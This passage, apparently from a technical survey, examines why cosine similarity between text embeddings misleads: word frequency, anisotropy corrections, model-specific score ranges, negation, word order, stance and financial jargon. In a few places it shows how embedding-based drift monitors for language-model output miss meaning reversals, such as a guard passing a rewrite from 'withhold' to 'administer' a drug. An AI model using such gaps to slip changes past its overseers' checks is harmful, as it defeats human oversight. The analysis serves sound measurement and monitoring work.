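Anisotropy raises the scores of unrelated texts. Word frequency has a different effect. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) report that BERT's cosines for common words are too low compared with human ratings.

Zhou and colleagues' main test used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. "Carry", for example, has different meanings in a sentence about camping gear and one about sound travelling over water. The researchers averaged the word's vectors over BERT's last four layers, computed the cosine for each pair and estimated how often the word occurs in BERT's training data. The cosine fell as frequency rose, both among same-meaning pairs and among different-meaning pairs. Frequency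 alone explained 13% of the variation in cosine among same-meaning pairs and 14% among different-meaning pairs. Its effect remained after they controlled for the word's number of senses, its part of speech and changes in its form.

They then tuned a cosine threshold, 0.8, to classify each pair as having the same meaning or different meanings. These classifications matched the experts' labels 66% of the time. Among the tenth of the pairs with the most frequent words, the experts had labelled 54% as having the same meaning, but only 25% passed the threshold.

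A second dataset, with graded ratings and pairs of different words, showed the same tendency, but accounting for word frequency did little to correct for it. A regression that predicted the human ratings from the cosine explained 44.3% of their variation, and adding frequency raised this to 44.6%.

Zhou and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and measured the radius of the smallest ball that contains the ten vectors. The radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency, so the vectors of common words tend to be more spread out. A two-dimensional example shows how this might lower their similarity scores. Suppose the centre of a ball is at distance 2 from the origin, and the comparison vector just touches the ball's edge. Seen from the origin, a ball of radius 1 covers 2·arcsin(1/2) = 60 degrees, while one of radius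 1.5 covers about 97 degrees. With a threshold of 0.8, only vectors within 37 degrees of the comparison vector pass. That range covers 61% of the smaller ball's angle but only 38% of the larger one's, so more uses of the frequent word fall below the threshold.

The argument covers only two dimensions, and Zhou and colleagues concede that it doesn't explain why frequent words also score low against other uses of themselves. Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting*, reproduced the effect and suspect that vector length is responsible. Frequent words have longer average vectors, and the cosine formula divides by length. That alone can't explain the effect, because scaling up a vector increases the dot product by the same factor and leaves the cosine unchanged. Length would matter only if the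 dot product didn't grow in proportion to it.

Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues' remedy divides the cosine by a factor that depends on each word's frequency. When comparing two uses of the same word, this is equivalent to using a different cosine threshold for each frequency. In a test on one dataset and one model, it raised recall from 75% to 84% and lowered precision from 64% to 61%. Both papers studied single-word vectors from BERT, so they don't show how large the effect is for pooled embeddings of whole texts.

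### What the corrections assume

Centring subtracts the mean of a reference collection from every embedding. It assumes that whatever all the texts share is irrelevant to the comparison. That assumption is dangerous in a study of entrenchment, where a growing shared component is exactly what the researcher is looking for. If the researcher centres each period's texts on that period's own mean, the sum of the centred vectors is zero, so

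Σ xᵢ · xⱼ (over i ≠ j) = −Σ ‖xᵢ‖²

If n text vectors are centred on their own mean and the centred vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between them is −1/(n − 1), or about −0.01 for 100 texts, regardless of their content. The mean therefore has to come from a reference collection that stays the same across periods.

Centring also fails if the dominant dimension varies a lot. Suppose one coordinate is +10 in half the embeddings and −10 in the rest, and the other coordinates, which encode the content, together have length 1. The mean of the large coordinate is 0, so centring does not change it. Two texts with unrelated content then score 100/101 = 0.99 if their large coordinates have the same sign, and two with identical content score (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98 if the signs differ. Timkey and van Schijndel found this kind of failure in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, another transformer.

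Standardising deals with the problem by dividing each centred dimension by its standard deviation. This assumes that every dimension deserves the same weight and that the problem lies in individual coordinates. It also cancels the arbitrary rescaling of dimensions in the Netflix example. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings of word pairs. Standardising was the most successful method they tested, and it helped everywhere except in BERT's early layers.

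Another method, called all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean and then removes the directions with the most variance, whether or not they line up with single coordinates. This assumes that those directions carry no meaning. The paper that introduced it suggests removing about one direction per hundred dimensions, or seven for BERT. The method generally helped, but for RoBERTa's last layer, removing only the first direction worked better than removing seven, and for GPT-2's last layer, no number gave a significant improvement.

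Whitening goes further and gives every direction the same variance. If μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the reference collection, it replaces each embedding x by

z = W(x − μ), where WΣWᵀ = I

Applying any invertible linear map to the original space leaves the cosines between whitened vectors unchanged, so whitening would also remove the indeterminacy in the hidden vectors of plain language models. But whitening assumes that a direction's variance is unrelated to its importance, and it magnifies directions that are mostly noise. It also requires a good estimate of Σ, which has 295,296 separate entries for 768 dimensions.

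Contrastive training changes the model instead of correcting its output. The loss pushes apart the embeddings of texts in the same batch, which spreads the embeddings out overall. This works to the extent that those texts are unrelated, and the temperature strongly affects how far the embeddings spread.

### The dispute over whether anisotropy does harm

Much of the evidence that anisotropy is harmful comes from similarity tests. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) lists several studies in which spreading the embeddings more evenly improved STS scores, and one in which it improved retrieval. It also cites Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), who found that more even embeddings don't necessarily improve clustering, and Mickus and colleagues (2024), who argue that there is a trade-off. Clustering and classification benefit when texts of the same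 class sit close together and far from other classes, but this creates dense and empty regions, so the embeddings can't also be spread evenly.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating two conditions as one. A model can give every text the same large component, which raises the average cosine, or it can concentrate its variance in a few directions, which can change how pairs rank by similarity. Parupudi measured both across 19 models. The share of variance in the most variable dimension best predicted how much another measure improved on cosine, with a linear correlation of 0.95. The correlation for the average cosine of random pairs was only 0.69. E5-large has a high random-pair average of 0.696, but its most variable dimension holds just 0.2% of the variance, and no alternative measure gave a usable improvement over cosine for this model.

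Parupudi counts nine models as bunched, and they are the ones in which a single dimension holds more than 1% of the variance. Rank-based measures beat cosine on these models. GPT-2 is the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one dimension. Rank-based measures compare the order of the entries, so that dimension counts as only one rank among 768, however large its value is.

To test whether the dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed the top ten from every model. On the nine models, cosine's average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the best alternative shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. On the ten well-spread models, removing the top directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so those directions contained useful information. Applying such a correction to every model by default is therefore a mistake.

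Changing the similarity measure or removing directions did not turn a plain language model into a good embedding model. Cosine averaged 0.602 on the well-spread group without any correction. The models with dominant dimensions include the 7-billion-parameter language models Qwen2.5 and Mistral, so the problem also occurs in models newer than GPT-2. It matters for any safety measure built on averaged hidden states, such as the Goal Drift Index.

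### Each model has its own range of scores

Even where cosine ranks pairs well, the starting point of the scale differs from model to model. Parupudi's random pairs of short texts give these averages. The last column shows how far a score of 0.8 lies along the way from the average to 1:

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Position of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 80% |
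| BGE-base | 0.316 | 71% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 66% |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 56% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 34% |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | below the average |

A cosine of 0.7 is far above the typical score for unrelated texts with all-mpnet-base, but almost exactly the typical score with E5-large. A drift monitor that raises an alarm when the cosine drops below 0.7 would therefore be very sensitive with the first model, but could miss a complete change of subject with the second.

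The *E5-large* model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face states that cosine scores fall between about 0.7 and 1.0. It calls this "known and expected" and attributes it to the training temperature of 0.01. In a discussion titled *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, an E5 developer adds that other models commonly use 0.05, and that 0.01 improved ranking in preliminary experiments. A match whose cosine is 0.1 higher than a non-match's gets about 22,000 times the weight in the loss at a temperature of 0.01, but only about seven times at 0.05, so at 0.05 training still pushes the non-match's score down.

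The range of the scores matters for a monitor with a fixed threshold, or for a study that reports an average cosine of 0.8 as evidence that texts are alike. According to the card, the range shouldn't be an issue because only the order of the scores matters, but that reasoning applies to search, where the program returns the ten best documents whatever their scores.

In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user, GiliGold, reported E5 scores for deliberately unrelated pairs. A sentence about record company profits and one about painting a canvas scored 0.748. A developer replied that the ranking of pairs was still informative and suggested a linear rescaling, 2(s − 0.85)/0.3, which maps the range from 0.7 to 1 onto −1 to 1 and gives that pair a score of −0.68. Like Tacheny's calibration, this makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change the ranking.

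A similarity threshold may not carry over even between versions of one model. According to the model card for *bge-base-en* (2023), from the Beijing research institute BAAI, scores range from about 0.6 to 1, so a score above 0.5 does not mean that two sentences are similar. BAAI advises users to choose a threshold based on the scores in their own data, and suggests 0.8, 0.85 or even 0.9. In September 2023 it released version 1.5, with a "more reasonable similarity distribution", and recommended switching. The new version works with the same code, so a program with a threshold of 0.85 would keep running after the switch, but that score would no longer indicate the same degree of similarity.

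Using one's own data matters because the range of scores also varies with the kind of text. In GiliGold's examples, unrelated sentences scored about 0.75, while the single words "glass" and "smelly" scored 0.84, and a string of random letters scored 0.82 against "here". One possible reason is that E5 expects the label "query:" before each text, and this shared label makes up a large part of a one-word input, though a handful of examples can't settle the cause. If short texts have a higher baseline, a language model's answers would appear to converge just by getting shorter. The random pairs that set the baseline should therefore match the texts under study in length and format.

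## Negation, word order and stance: opposite sentences with near-identical scores

A baseline from random pairs helps a researcher recognise unrelated texts, but not texts that contradict each other on the same topic, because these often score near the top of a model's range. Researchers study such cases with minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in one small, controlled way, such as an added "not".

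*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives an example of a sentence that scores as more similar to its negation than to a paraphrase. Human raters gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" a similarity of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The embedding model gte-base-en-v1.5 gives these two sentences a cosine similarity of 0.82, but it gives the first sentence and its negation 0.94.

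### Negations against paraphrases

Cao tested eight embedding models that rank well on MTEB, from the GTE, BGE, E5 and mxbai families, with two older sentence-embedding models as baselines. A program added or removed a "not" in the first sentence of each STS Benchmark pair. Cao then checked whether the original sentence had a higher cosine similarity with its negation or with the other sentence in the pair.

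| Human rating of the benchmark pair | Negation scores higher |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 23% |

The error is in the last row, where a contradiction scores higher than a near-perfect paraphrase almost one time in four. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so the "not" does affect the scores, but too weakly. The 99% is not really an error, because raters also consider a contradiction about the same scene more similar than the lowest-rated pairs, which share a topic at most.

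Cao also used SemAntoNeg, a harder test that combines negation with antonyms. For example, "I am not guilty" means the same as "I am innocent", although the two share few words. The embedding model has to pick the right paraphrase from three candidates, so guessing scores 33.3%. The two baselines averaged 33.3%, and the eight newer models averaged 58.6%. Cao then tested three embedding models built on large language models. One of them, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, scored 81.8%, but SFR-Embedding-2_R, which is about the same size, scored 58.5%.

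### Re-weighting the dimensions

Cao suspected that the embeddings contain the negation but that the cosine gives it too little weight. The proposed fix leaves the embedding model alone and multiplies each dimension of its output by a weight. Learning the weights requires triplets of a text T, a paraphrase P and a negation N. Because a cosine is a sum over dimensions, so is the difference between two cosines:

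cos(T, P) − cos(T, N) = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_D

A dimension with a large positive v helps to put the paraphrase ahead of the negation. Cao averages each v over the training triplets, divides the averages by the largest one to get v̄, and sets the weights to

wₖ = exp(a·v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a·v̄ⱼ)

The constant a controls how unequal the weights are. At a = 0 they are all the same and the cosines don't change.

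A made-up example with three dimensions shows the effect. Let the original sentence be T = (2, 2, 1), its paraphrase P = (−1, 2, 2) and its negation N = (2, 2, −1), so that the first dimension reflects wording and the third reflects negation. The cosine with T is 4/9 ≈ 0.44 for the paraphrase and 7/9 ≈ 0.78 for the negation. The three values of v are −6/9, 0 and 3/9, which become −2, 0 and 1 after division by the largest. With a = 1, the weights are proportional to 0.14, 1 and 2.72. After weighting, the paraphrase's cosine rises to 0.96 and the negation's falls to −0.29.

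Real embeddings don't separate wording from negation so neatly, and the gains are smaller. These are the average accuracies of the eight models:

| Test | Source of the weights | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple negation | Simple negation | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| SemAntoNeg | Simple negation | 58.6% | 61.0% |
| SemAntoNeg | 200 SemAntoNeg examples | 59.2% | 73.7% |

Weights learned from an added "not" carry over poorly to antonyms and double negation, so a user needs examples of the kind of reversal that will occur in practice. The method needs few such examples. Going from 200 to 1,000 added less than 1.5 points, and even gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct gained almost six points from 200.

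Cao describes the problem as a conflict between tasks. Search needs embeddings that depend mainly on topic, because a search for a drug's side effects should also find a page denying that it has any. Sentiment analysis and entailment need embeddings that change substantially when a "not" is added. The STS ratings mostly reflect topic, and re-weighting lowered the models' correlation with them from 86.6 to 85.7. Cao worries that fine-tuning a model on negation could hurt search more seriously, and therefore applies the weights only in tasks where negation matters and keeps the original embeddings for the rest, which requires knowing in advance which kind of task it is.

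### Small transformations and the case for Euclidean distance

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, compared 18 similarity measures. For text, they took descriptions of programming tasks from the website Stack Overflow and replaced words with synonyms or antonyms, added or removed negations, changed the word order, or translated the description into French. They also paired unrelated descriptions. For code, they compared programs that behave identically, programs with a small change that alters their behaviour, programs for unrelated tasks, versions of one program in different languages, and simple and complex solutions to the same problem.

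The abstract contrasts embedding methods, which give 0.82 to 0.99 to pairs that differ in meaning, with language models, which give 0.00 to 0.29 when asked to judge the similarity. The average scores on text are less extreme for models that produce one embedding per text:

| Method | Synonyms | Negation | Antonyms | Unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all-MiniLM | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
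| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The range from 0.82 to 0.99 matches the scores of two other methods. BERTScore, which compares texts token by token, gave 0.95 to negated pairs and 0.82 to unrelated ones. CodeBERT, a model for program code, gave 0.97 even to unrelated programs. The four embedding models in the table easily recognise unrelated texts, but three of them score a negation above a synonym, and the fourth hardly distinguishes the two.

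The range of the language models' scores also makes them look better than they are. GPT-4o scored programs with altered behaviour at 0.62 and DeepSeek-V3 scored them at 0.78, while both scored equivalent programs at 0.97. Language models also have trouble with negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy on positive prompts for most of the models tested, but significantly lower accuracy on negated prompts for all of them.

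Nikiema and colleagues also report that Euclidean distance improves on cosine by 24 to 66% with the same embeddings. For vectors of length 1 that can't be an improvement in ranking, because the two measures then put pairs in the same order. The figure comes from CodeBERT, whose average scores were:

| Pair of programs | Cosine | Euclidean score | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered behaviour | 0.999 | 0.758 | 24% |
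| Same behaviour, rewritten | 0.998 | 0.688 | 31% |
| Same task, different language | 0.992 | 0.595 | 40% |
| Unrelated tasks | 0.966 | 0.331 | 66% |

The "improvement" is the drop in score for the two kinds of pairs that should score low, but the scores of equivalent programs also dropped, by 31% and 40%. The order of the four rows is unchanged, and programs with altered behaviour still score highest. Nikiema and colleagues treat 0.8 as a typical minimum for equivalent programs. Applied to the Euclidean scores, that threshold would reject every kind of pair, including the equivalent ones. The dot products they report equal the cosines to three decimals, as they would for vectors of length 1, so the Euclidean scores seem to give the same information as the cosines on a stretched scale.

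On text, Euclidean distance did slightly worse, for example raising all-MiniLM's score for negated pairs from 0.90 to 0.93. Jaccard similarity lowered the scores by 20 to 25%, but this comparison includes only altered pairs, not paraphrases. It therefore can't show whether Jaccard similarity separates the two better or just gives lower scores.

### Flights in the wrong direction

Swapping two words can reverse a text's meaning. Jina AI, which sells embedding models, reported that its jina-embeddings-v3 gives "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin" a cosine similarity of 0.9884. Two sentences about having dinner before or after a film scored 0.9833. "Coffee tastes better than tea" and its reverse scored 0.9457 with a Jina model and 0.9723 with bge-base-en-v1.5.

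Jina AI also randomly shuffled the words of 180 sentences. The average cosine between the original and shuffled versions was 0.947 for three-token sentences and 0.874 for 30-token sentences. Larger models hardly helped, with scores differing only slightly across three BGE models of 33 million to 335 million parameters.

For a fix, Jina AI fine-tuned two older or smaller models on about 11,000 examples, using altered sentences as hard negatives. The training took five minutes. Around 10,000 of the examples concerned negation, which is also where the scores changed most:

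| Pair | Jina model before | After | BGE before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing by the table / far from the table | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Dinner before the film / after it | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Coffee better than tea / the reverse | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

These are single hand-picked pairs, and the table has no column for true paraphrases, whose scores may have fallen as well. The flight example has the same weakness. A cosine of 0.9884 is an error for a travel website only if a correct rewording, such as "Berlin to Amsterdam by plane", scores lower. It probably does, given how the model scores small edits, but Jina AI doesn't report that score.

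### Opposing opinions on one topic

People who disagree usually make different points instead of negating each other's sentences, so opposing arguments can have few words in common. In *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) took 430,034 arguments from Kialo, a debating website where users label each argument as for or against the claim above it. They embedded pairs of arguments with all-mpnet-base-v2 and compared the cosine similarities of agreeing and opposing pairs.

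The two distributions were almost the same, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.004 (identical distributions have a divergence of 0). NV-Embed-v1, a much larger model that led MTEB at the time, had the same problem. This undermines any study that infers agreement from an average cosine. If agreeing and opposing arguments score alike, a community evenly split on a question has about the same average as a unanimous one.

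Ghafouri and colleagues then fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2 on triplets of a claim, an argument for it (pro) and an argument against it (con). With d as the distance between embeddings, the loss for one triplet is

max(0, d(claim, pro) − d(claim, con) + margin)

The loss reaches 0 once the opposing argument is farther from the claim than the supporting one by at least the margin. The "hybrid" version uses this loss for half of the training and a loss on pairs for the other half. The researchers either retrained the whole model or used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. All debates in the test set were new to the model.

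| Version | Divergence between agreeing and opposing pairs | Rank correlation on the STS Benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.004 | 0.83 |
| Hybrid with LoRA, margin 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Hybrid with LoRA, margin 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Hybrid, whole model, margin 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Cao's conflict between topic and negation also appears here for stance, but only in the last two rows. Much of the separation came without a measurable drop in performance on the older task. *TATA* (2023) avoids the conflict differently, by training one kind of embedding that depends on the topic and another that doesn't, then using both to classify stance.

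Ghafouri and colleagues also searched 2.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress for "Abortion is healthcare". Four of the original model's five best matches came from Republicans who rejected the statement, including one that read "Stop pretending abortion is healthcare". All five of the fine-tuned model's best matches came from Democrats. Using party as a stand-in for stance, 76% of the original model's results above a cosine of 0.70 were correct, compared with 91% of the fine-tuned model's.

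But fine-tuning also reduced the number of results from 129 to 47, and the number of correct ones from 98 to 43. For "Abortion is murder", with a threshold of 0.60, correct results fell from 95 to 12. Fine-tuning lowered scores generally, which made the threshold stricter in effect, and this may explain part of the higher precision. Ghafouri and colleagues present the search as a demonstration, not an evaluation.

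### Wording and meaning in the same test

Most of these tests don't separate changes in meaning from changes in wording. Negating an instruction adds a word and keeps the rest, while paraphrasing it replaces most of the words, so a model that only measured changes in wording would score negations above paraphrases. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tried to separate the two by using four variants of each of 20 sentences: the same meaning in similar words, the same meaning in different words, the opposite meaning in similar words, and the opposite meaning in different words.

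Frias tested nine configurations of seven embedding models on two tasks. One task tests whether two hypotheses are the same, and the other tests whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Frias reports the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings, where 0.5 is chance.

When Frias compared reversals in similar words with paraphrases in different words, as a naive test would, the paraphrase almost never had the higher similarity score. AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.04 in the others. With the overlap in wording held constant, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. On reversals and paraphrases that both stayed close to the original wording, the two best models, from the BGE and mxbai families, reached 0.79 to 0.90. These models'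 embeddings do reflect the reversal, but a thorough rewording changes them more.

Cao's 23% error rate therefore measures wording as well as meaning. It is a poor estimate of what the models represent, but still a reasonable estimate of how often they would fail in use, because real negations and paraphrases differ in wording in the same way. In Frias's test, the best threshold shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording, and a program can't determine which kind of pair it has from the cosine alone.

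Frias also tested a drift guard from a working system, designed to raise an alarm if a rewritten instruction had a cosine below 0.60 with the original. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, none of which scored below 0.832. One of them, which scored 0.9608, changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness. A higher threshold would not have helped much, since even the best one for the test data barely beat guessing. Changing "must" to "should", or changing a quantity, moved the embedding even less than negation did.

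Obvious repairs also failed. Switching to the mxbai model gave results no better than chance. Frias also used the pairs from the four-variant test to fit a rule that combined the cosine with the share of words the two texts had in common, then applied the rule to the two sets of rewrites used on the drift guard. It scored 0.750 on the first set but only 0.533, close to chance, on the second, which was written in a separate session.

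The study is small, with 80 pairs in the main test, labels from one annotator and a single deployed system. Its exact figures could easily change with other texts. The tendency of similarity scores to track wording rather than meaning is less likely to change, because it comes from how people write negations and paraphrases.

### Whether newer models do better

The models in these tests mostly date from 2024 or earlier. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven models released between 2021 and 2026 on sentences from film reviews, to see whether their embeddings separate positive from negative verdicts. Its measures include a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict the verdict from the embedding. The retrieval score shows how consistently a sentence's nearest neighbours share its verdict, and would be about 50 if sentences were ranked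 at random. The margin is the average cosine similarity of pairs with the same verdict minus that of pairs with opposite verdicts.

| Model | Year | Probe accuracy | Retrieval score | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 2021 | 77.4% | 54.8 | 0.015 |
| E5-large-v2 | 2022 | 89.7% | 72.2 | 0.023 |
| BGE-large | 2023 | 86.8% | 73.0 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 2025 | 91.3% | 64.3 | 0.029 |
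| Jina-v5-small | 2026 | 86.2% | 63.2 | 0.039 |
| Harrier-0.6B | 2026 | 90.8% | 73.6 | 0.034 |

A probe can recover the verdict from the newest embeddings about nine times out of ten, yet the retrieval scores have not improved since 2022. The tiny margins are weaker evidence than they look, because they depend on each model's range of scores. Even for the topic of news articles, which embedding models handle well, Moghadasi found margins of only 0.02 to 0.08. For Harrier-0.6B, the margin was 0.043 for topic and 0.026 for stance on climate change. The retrieval scores avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the cosines.

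Moghadasi trained a small extra network on 4,000 labelled sentences to correct the scores. This raised Harrier-0.6B's retrieval score from 73.6 to 91.8 but lowered its rank correlation on the STS Benchmark from 82.5 to 42.4, a far larger loss than Cao or Ghafouri and colleagues saw. Joining the new embedding to the original one brought the correlation back up to 78.1.

Some recent embedding models are better at recognising negated antonyms. Scores on SemAntoNeg rose from 33% to 59%, and to 82% for one larger model, though other recent models Cao tested stayed below 60%. None of these studies tested the current leaders, such as Octen-8B or Gemini Embedding 2, and the largest model Moghadasi tested has 4 billion parameters. We therefore don't know whether the best embedding models of 2026 still confuse a sentence with its negation.

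Cosine can still be useful for ordinary comparisons. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared embedding distances for 200 pairs of discussion excerpts with ratings from two language models of how similar each pair was in overall meaning. Larger distances tended to go with lower similarity ratings, with rank correlations of −0.861 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.717 for Claude Opus 5. But excerpts like these differ in many ways at once, including subject matter, so a measure can rank the pairs well and still miss the rare pair that differs only in a "not".

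### Causes, established and suspected

One explanation, from the distributional hypothesis, is that opposites have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) calls this a well-known puzzle and gives the example of "hot" and "cold", which often have a high cosine similarity because both are about temperature. The effect is well documented for single words. It likely carries over to embeddings of whole texts, but none of the experiments above isolates it.

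A shortage of hard negatives is a better-supported cause. The contrastive loss depends only on the texts in the batch. Suppose a match has a cosine of 0.9, a thousand unrelated non-matches have 0.1, and the temperature is 0.05. The loss is then about 0.0001, so training barely changes the model, even if it handles negation badly. Adding one negated sentence with a cosine of 0.9 raises the loss to about 0.69, and training then pushes the scores of the match and the negated sentence apart.

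Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a BERT-based model on examples of negation and hedging written by language models. The model became much better at handling negation and stayed competitive on general benchmarks. Together with the results from Kialo, this shows that suitable negative examples help, but it doesn't prove that their absence caused the problem.

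Moghadasi goes further and argues that ordinary training itself removes the difference between positive and negative verdicts from the cosine, because "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" look like an ideal match. The evidence is indirect. Switching Jina-v5-small from its search setting to its classification setting raised its retrieval score from 63.2 to 73.8, about half of the gain from the extra network, so the setting explains only part of the problem. Moghadasi concedes that a test on one model can't isolate the effect of training. Jina AI similarly suspects that contrastive training makes models forget word order, but gives no measurements before and after training.

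Pooling can also contribute in principle. If every token had a fixed vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, adding "not" to a sentence of n tokens would give a cosine of √(n/(n + 1)) with the original. That is 0.95 for ten tokens and 0.98 for 30. Replacing half of the ten tokens with synonyms would give 0.5, and swapping Berlin and Amsterdam would give exactly 1. In a real model, the layers before pooling change each token's vector according to its position and neighbours, which is why the flight sentences score slightly below 1.

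But averaging can't be the main cause. The model bge-base-en-v1.5 uses the vector of a special first token instead of averaging, yet Jina AI found that it gives "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and a scrambled version a cosine of 0.9304. The score from jina-embeddings-v3, which does average, is almost the same at 0.9295.

The best-established part of the explanation is that embeddings contain the information that distinguishes opposite sentences, but this information has little influence on the score. In Moghadasi's probes, the direction that separates positive from negative reviews accounted for 4.3% of the variance in Qwen3-Embedding-4B and 6.6% in Harrier-0.6B, so other differences between texts easily outweigh it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found something similar for negation in the text encoder of a model that matches text with images. Adding "not" moved the embedding by 31%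 of its length in a fairly consistent direction across concepts, but the similarity score reflected this shift poorly.

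## Specialised text, long text and replaced embedding models

The negation tests used short, everyday English texts, much like those that embedding models train on. Domain shift, a difference between a model's training texts and the texts it compares, can also make scores wrong.

### How specialised language changes the score

An embedding model splits an unfamiliar technical term into fragments and computes its embedding from those fragments and the surrounding words. A model trained on few medical texts may give "hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "hypotension" (low blood pressure) very similar embeddings, because the two words look alike and occur in similar sentences.

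Familiar words can have special senses. In *FinMTEB*, Tang and Yang (2025) give the example of "liability", which is a neutral word for legal responsibility in general use but has negative connotations in finance, where it suggests obligations and risks. They also point to boilerplate, the standard wording that companies repeat across reports, such as "The company's performance is subject to various risks".

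Boilerplate can make two documents that disagree look almost identical. Suppose two annual reports each contain three boilerplate sentences and one sales forecast. The first company expects sales to rise and the second expects them to fall. Give every sentence a vector of length 1, let all the boilerplate sentences share the vector b, and let the forecasts f₁ and f₂ be at right angles to b, with a cosine of 0.4 between them. Adding up the sentences gives 3b + f₁ and 3b + f₂, so

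cos = (9 + 0.4) / (9 + 1) = 0.94

A third company makes the same forecast as the first, but its report follows another country's rules, and its boilerplate is at right angles to b. The cosine between the first and third reports is (0 + 1)/10 = 0.10. Real boilerplate from two countries would overlap more, which would narrow the gap between the two scores. Deleting the boilerplate before computing the embeddings changes the scores to 0.4 and 1, so the reports with the same forecast correctly score higher.

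Language models produce boilerplate too, such as disclaimers and stock refusals. If an update puts the same disclaimer in front of every answer, the average cosine similarity between the answers will probably rise even though their claims haven't changed.

### Finance: word counts against embedding models

Tang and Yang built FinMTEB as a financial counterpart to MTEB. It has 64 datasets, 35 in English and 29 in Chinese, covering seven tasks. The texts come from news, annual reports, regulatory filings and earnings call transcripts. Sentences in FinMTEB average 26 tokens, compared with 18 in MTEB. On the English datasets, Tang and Yang tested 14 embedding models and a simple baseline that represents each text by its word counts.

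The similarity column below gives the rank correlation between cosines and human ratings. The last column averages the scores on all seven tasks.

| Model | Type | Similarity | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts | Baseline | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Echo | General | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Fin-E5 | Adapted to finance | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| FinBERT | Adapted to finance | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| voyage-3-large | General, commercial | 0.41 | 0.68 |
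| E5-Mistral-7B | General | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| BERT | General | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | General | 0.34 | 0.63 |

Word counts scored higher than every embedding model on sentence similarity, but did badly at most other tasks. On retrieval they scored only 0.21, compared with 0.75 for voyage-3-large. Adapting models to finance improved their similarity scores, but not enough to match word counts. FinBERT scored 0.04 higher than BERT, and Fin-E5, which Tang and Yang made by training E5-Mistral on synthetic financial questions and documents, scored 0.05 higher than E5-Mistral.

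The paper's discussion contradicts its table in several places. In the discussion, Tang and Yang report a similarity score of 0.6692 for bge-large, 38% above word counts, but the table lists 0.3396. They also report 0.4342 as the highest similarity score of any embedding model, but the table lists 0.4380 for Echo. The table is probably more reliable, since its averages match its individual task scores to within rounding.

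Tang and Yang offer two explanations for the success of word counts, and neither is fully convincing. They say boilerplate adds noise to the embeddings, but word counts include the boilerplate too. They also argue that texts share fewer words when they use specialised terms, but that should hurt word counts most. Word counts may instead do well because the human ratings depend on small changes of wording between otherwise similar passages. A changed word always alters the counts, while an embedding model may represent the old and new words as near-synonyms. Only two of the 35 English datasets measure similarity, and both come from annual reports, so the result may not hold for financial news or conversations about money.

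Tang and Yang ran seven general models on random samples from MTEB, a general benchmark, and FinMTEB, a financial one. In classification, the choice of benchmark accounted for almost 14 times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of model. The comparison can't isolate the effect of financial language, because the datasets may also differ in difficulty, but it does show that a model's score on general text poorly predicts its score on financial text.

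### Program code: a smaller loss

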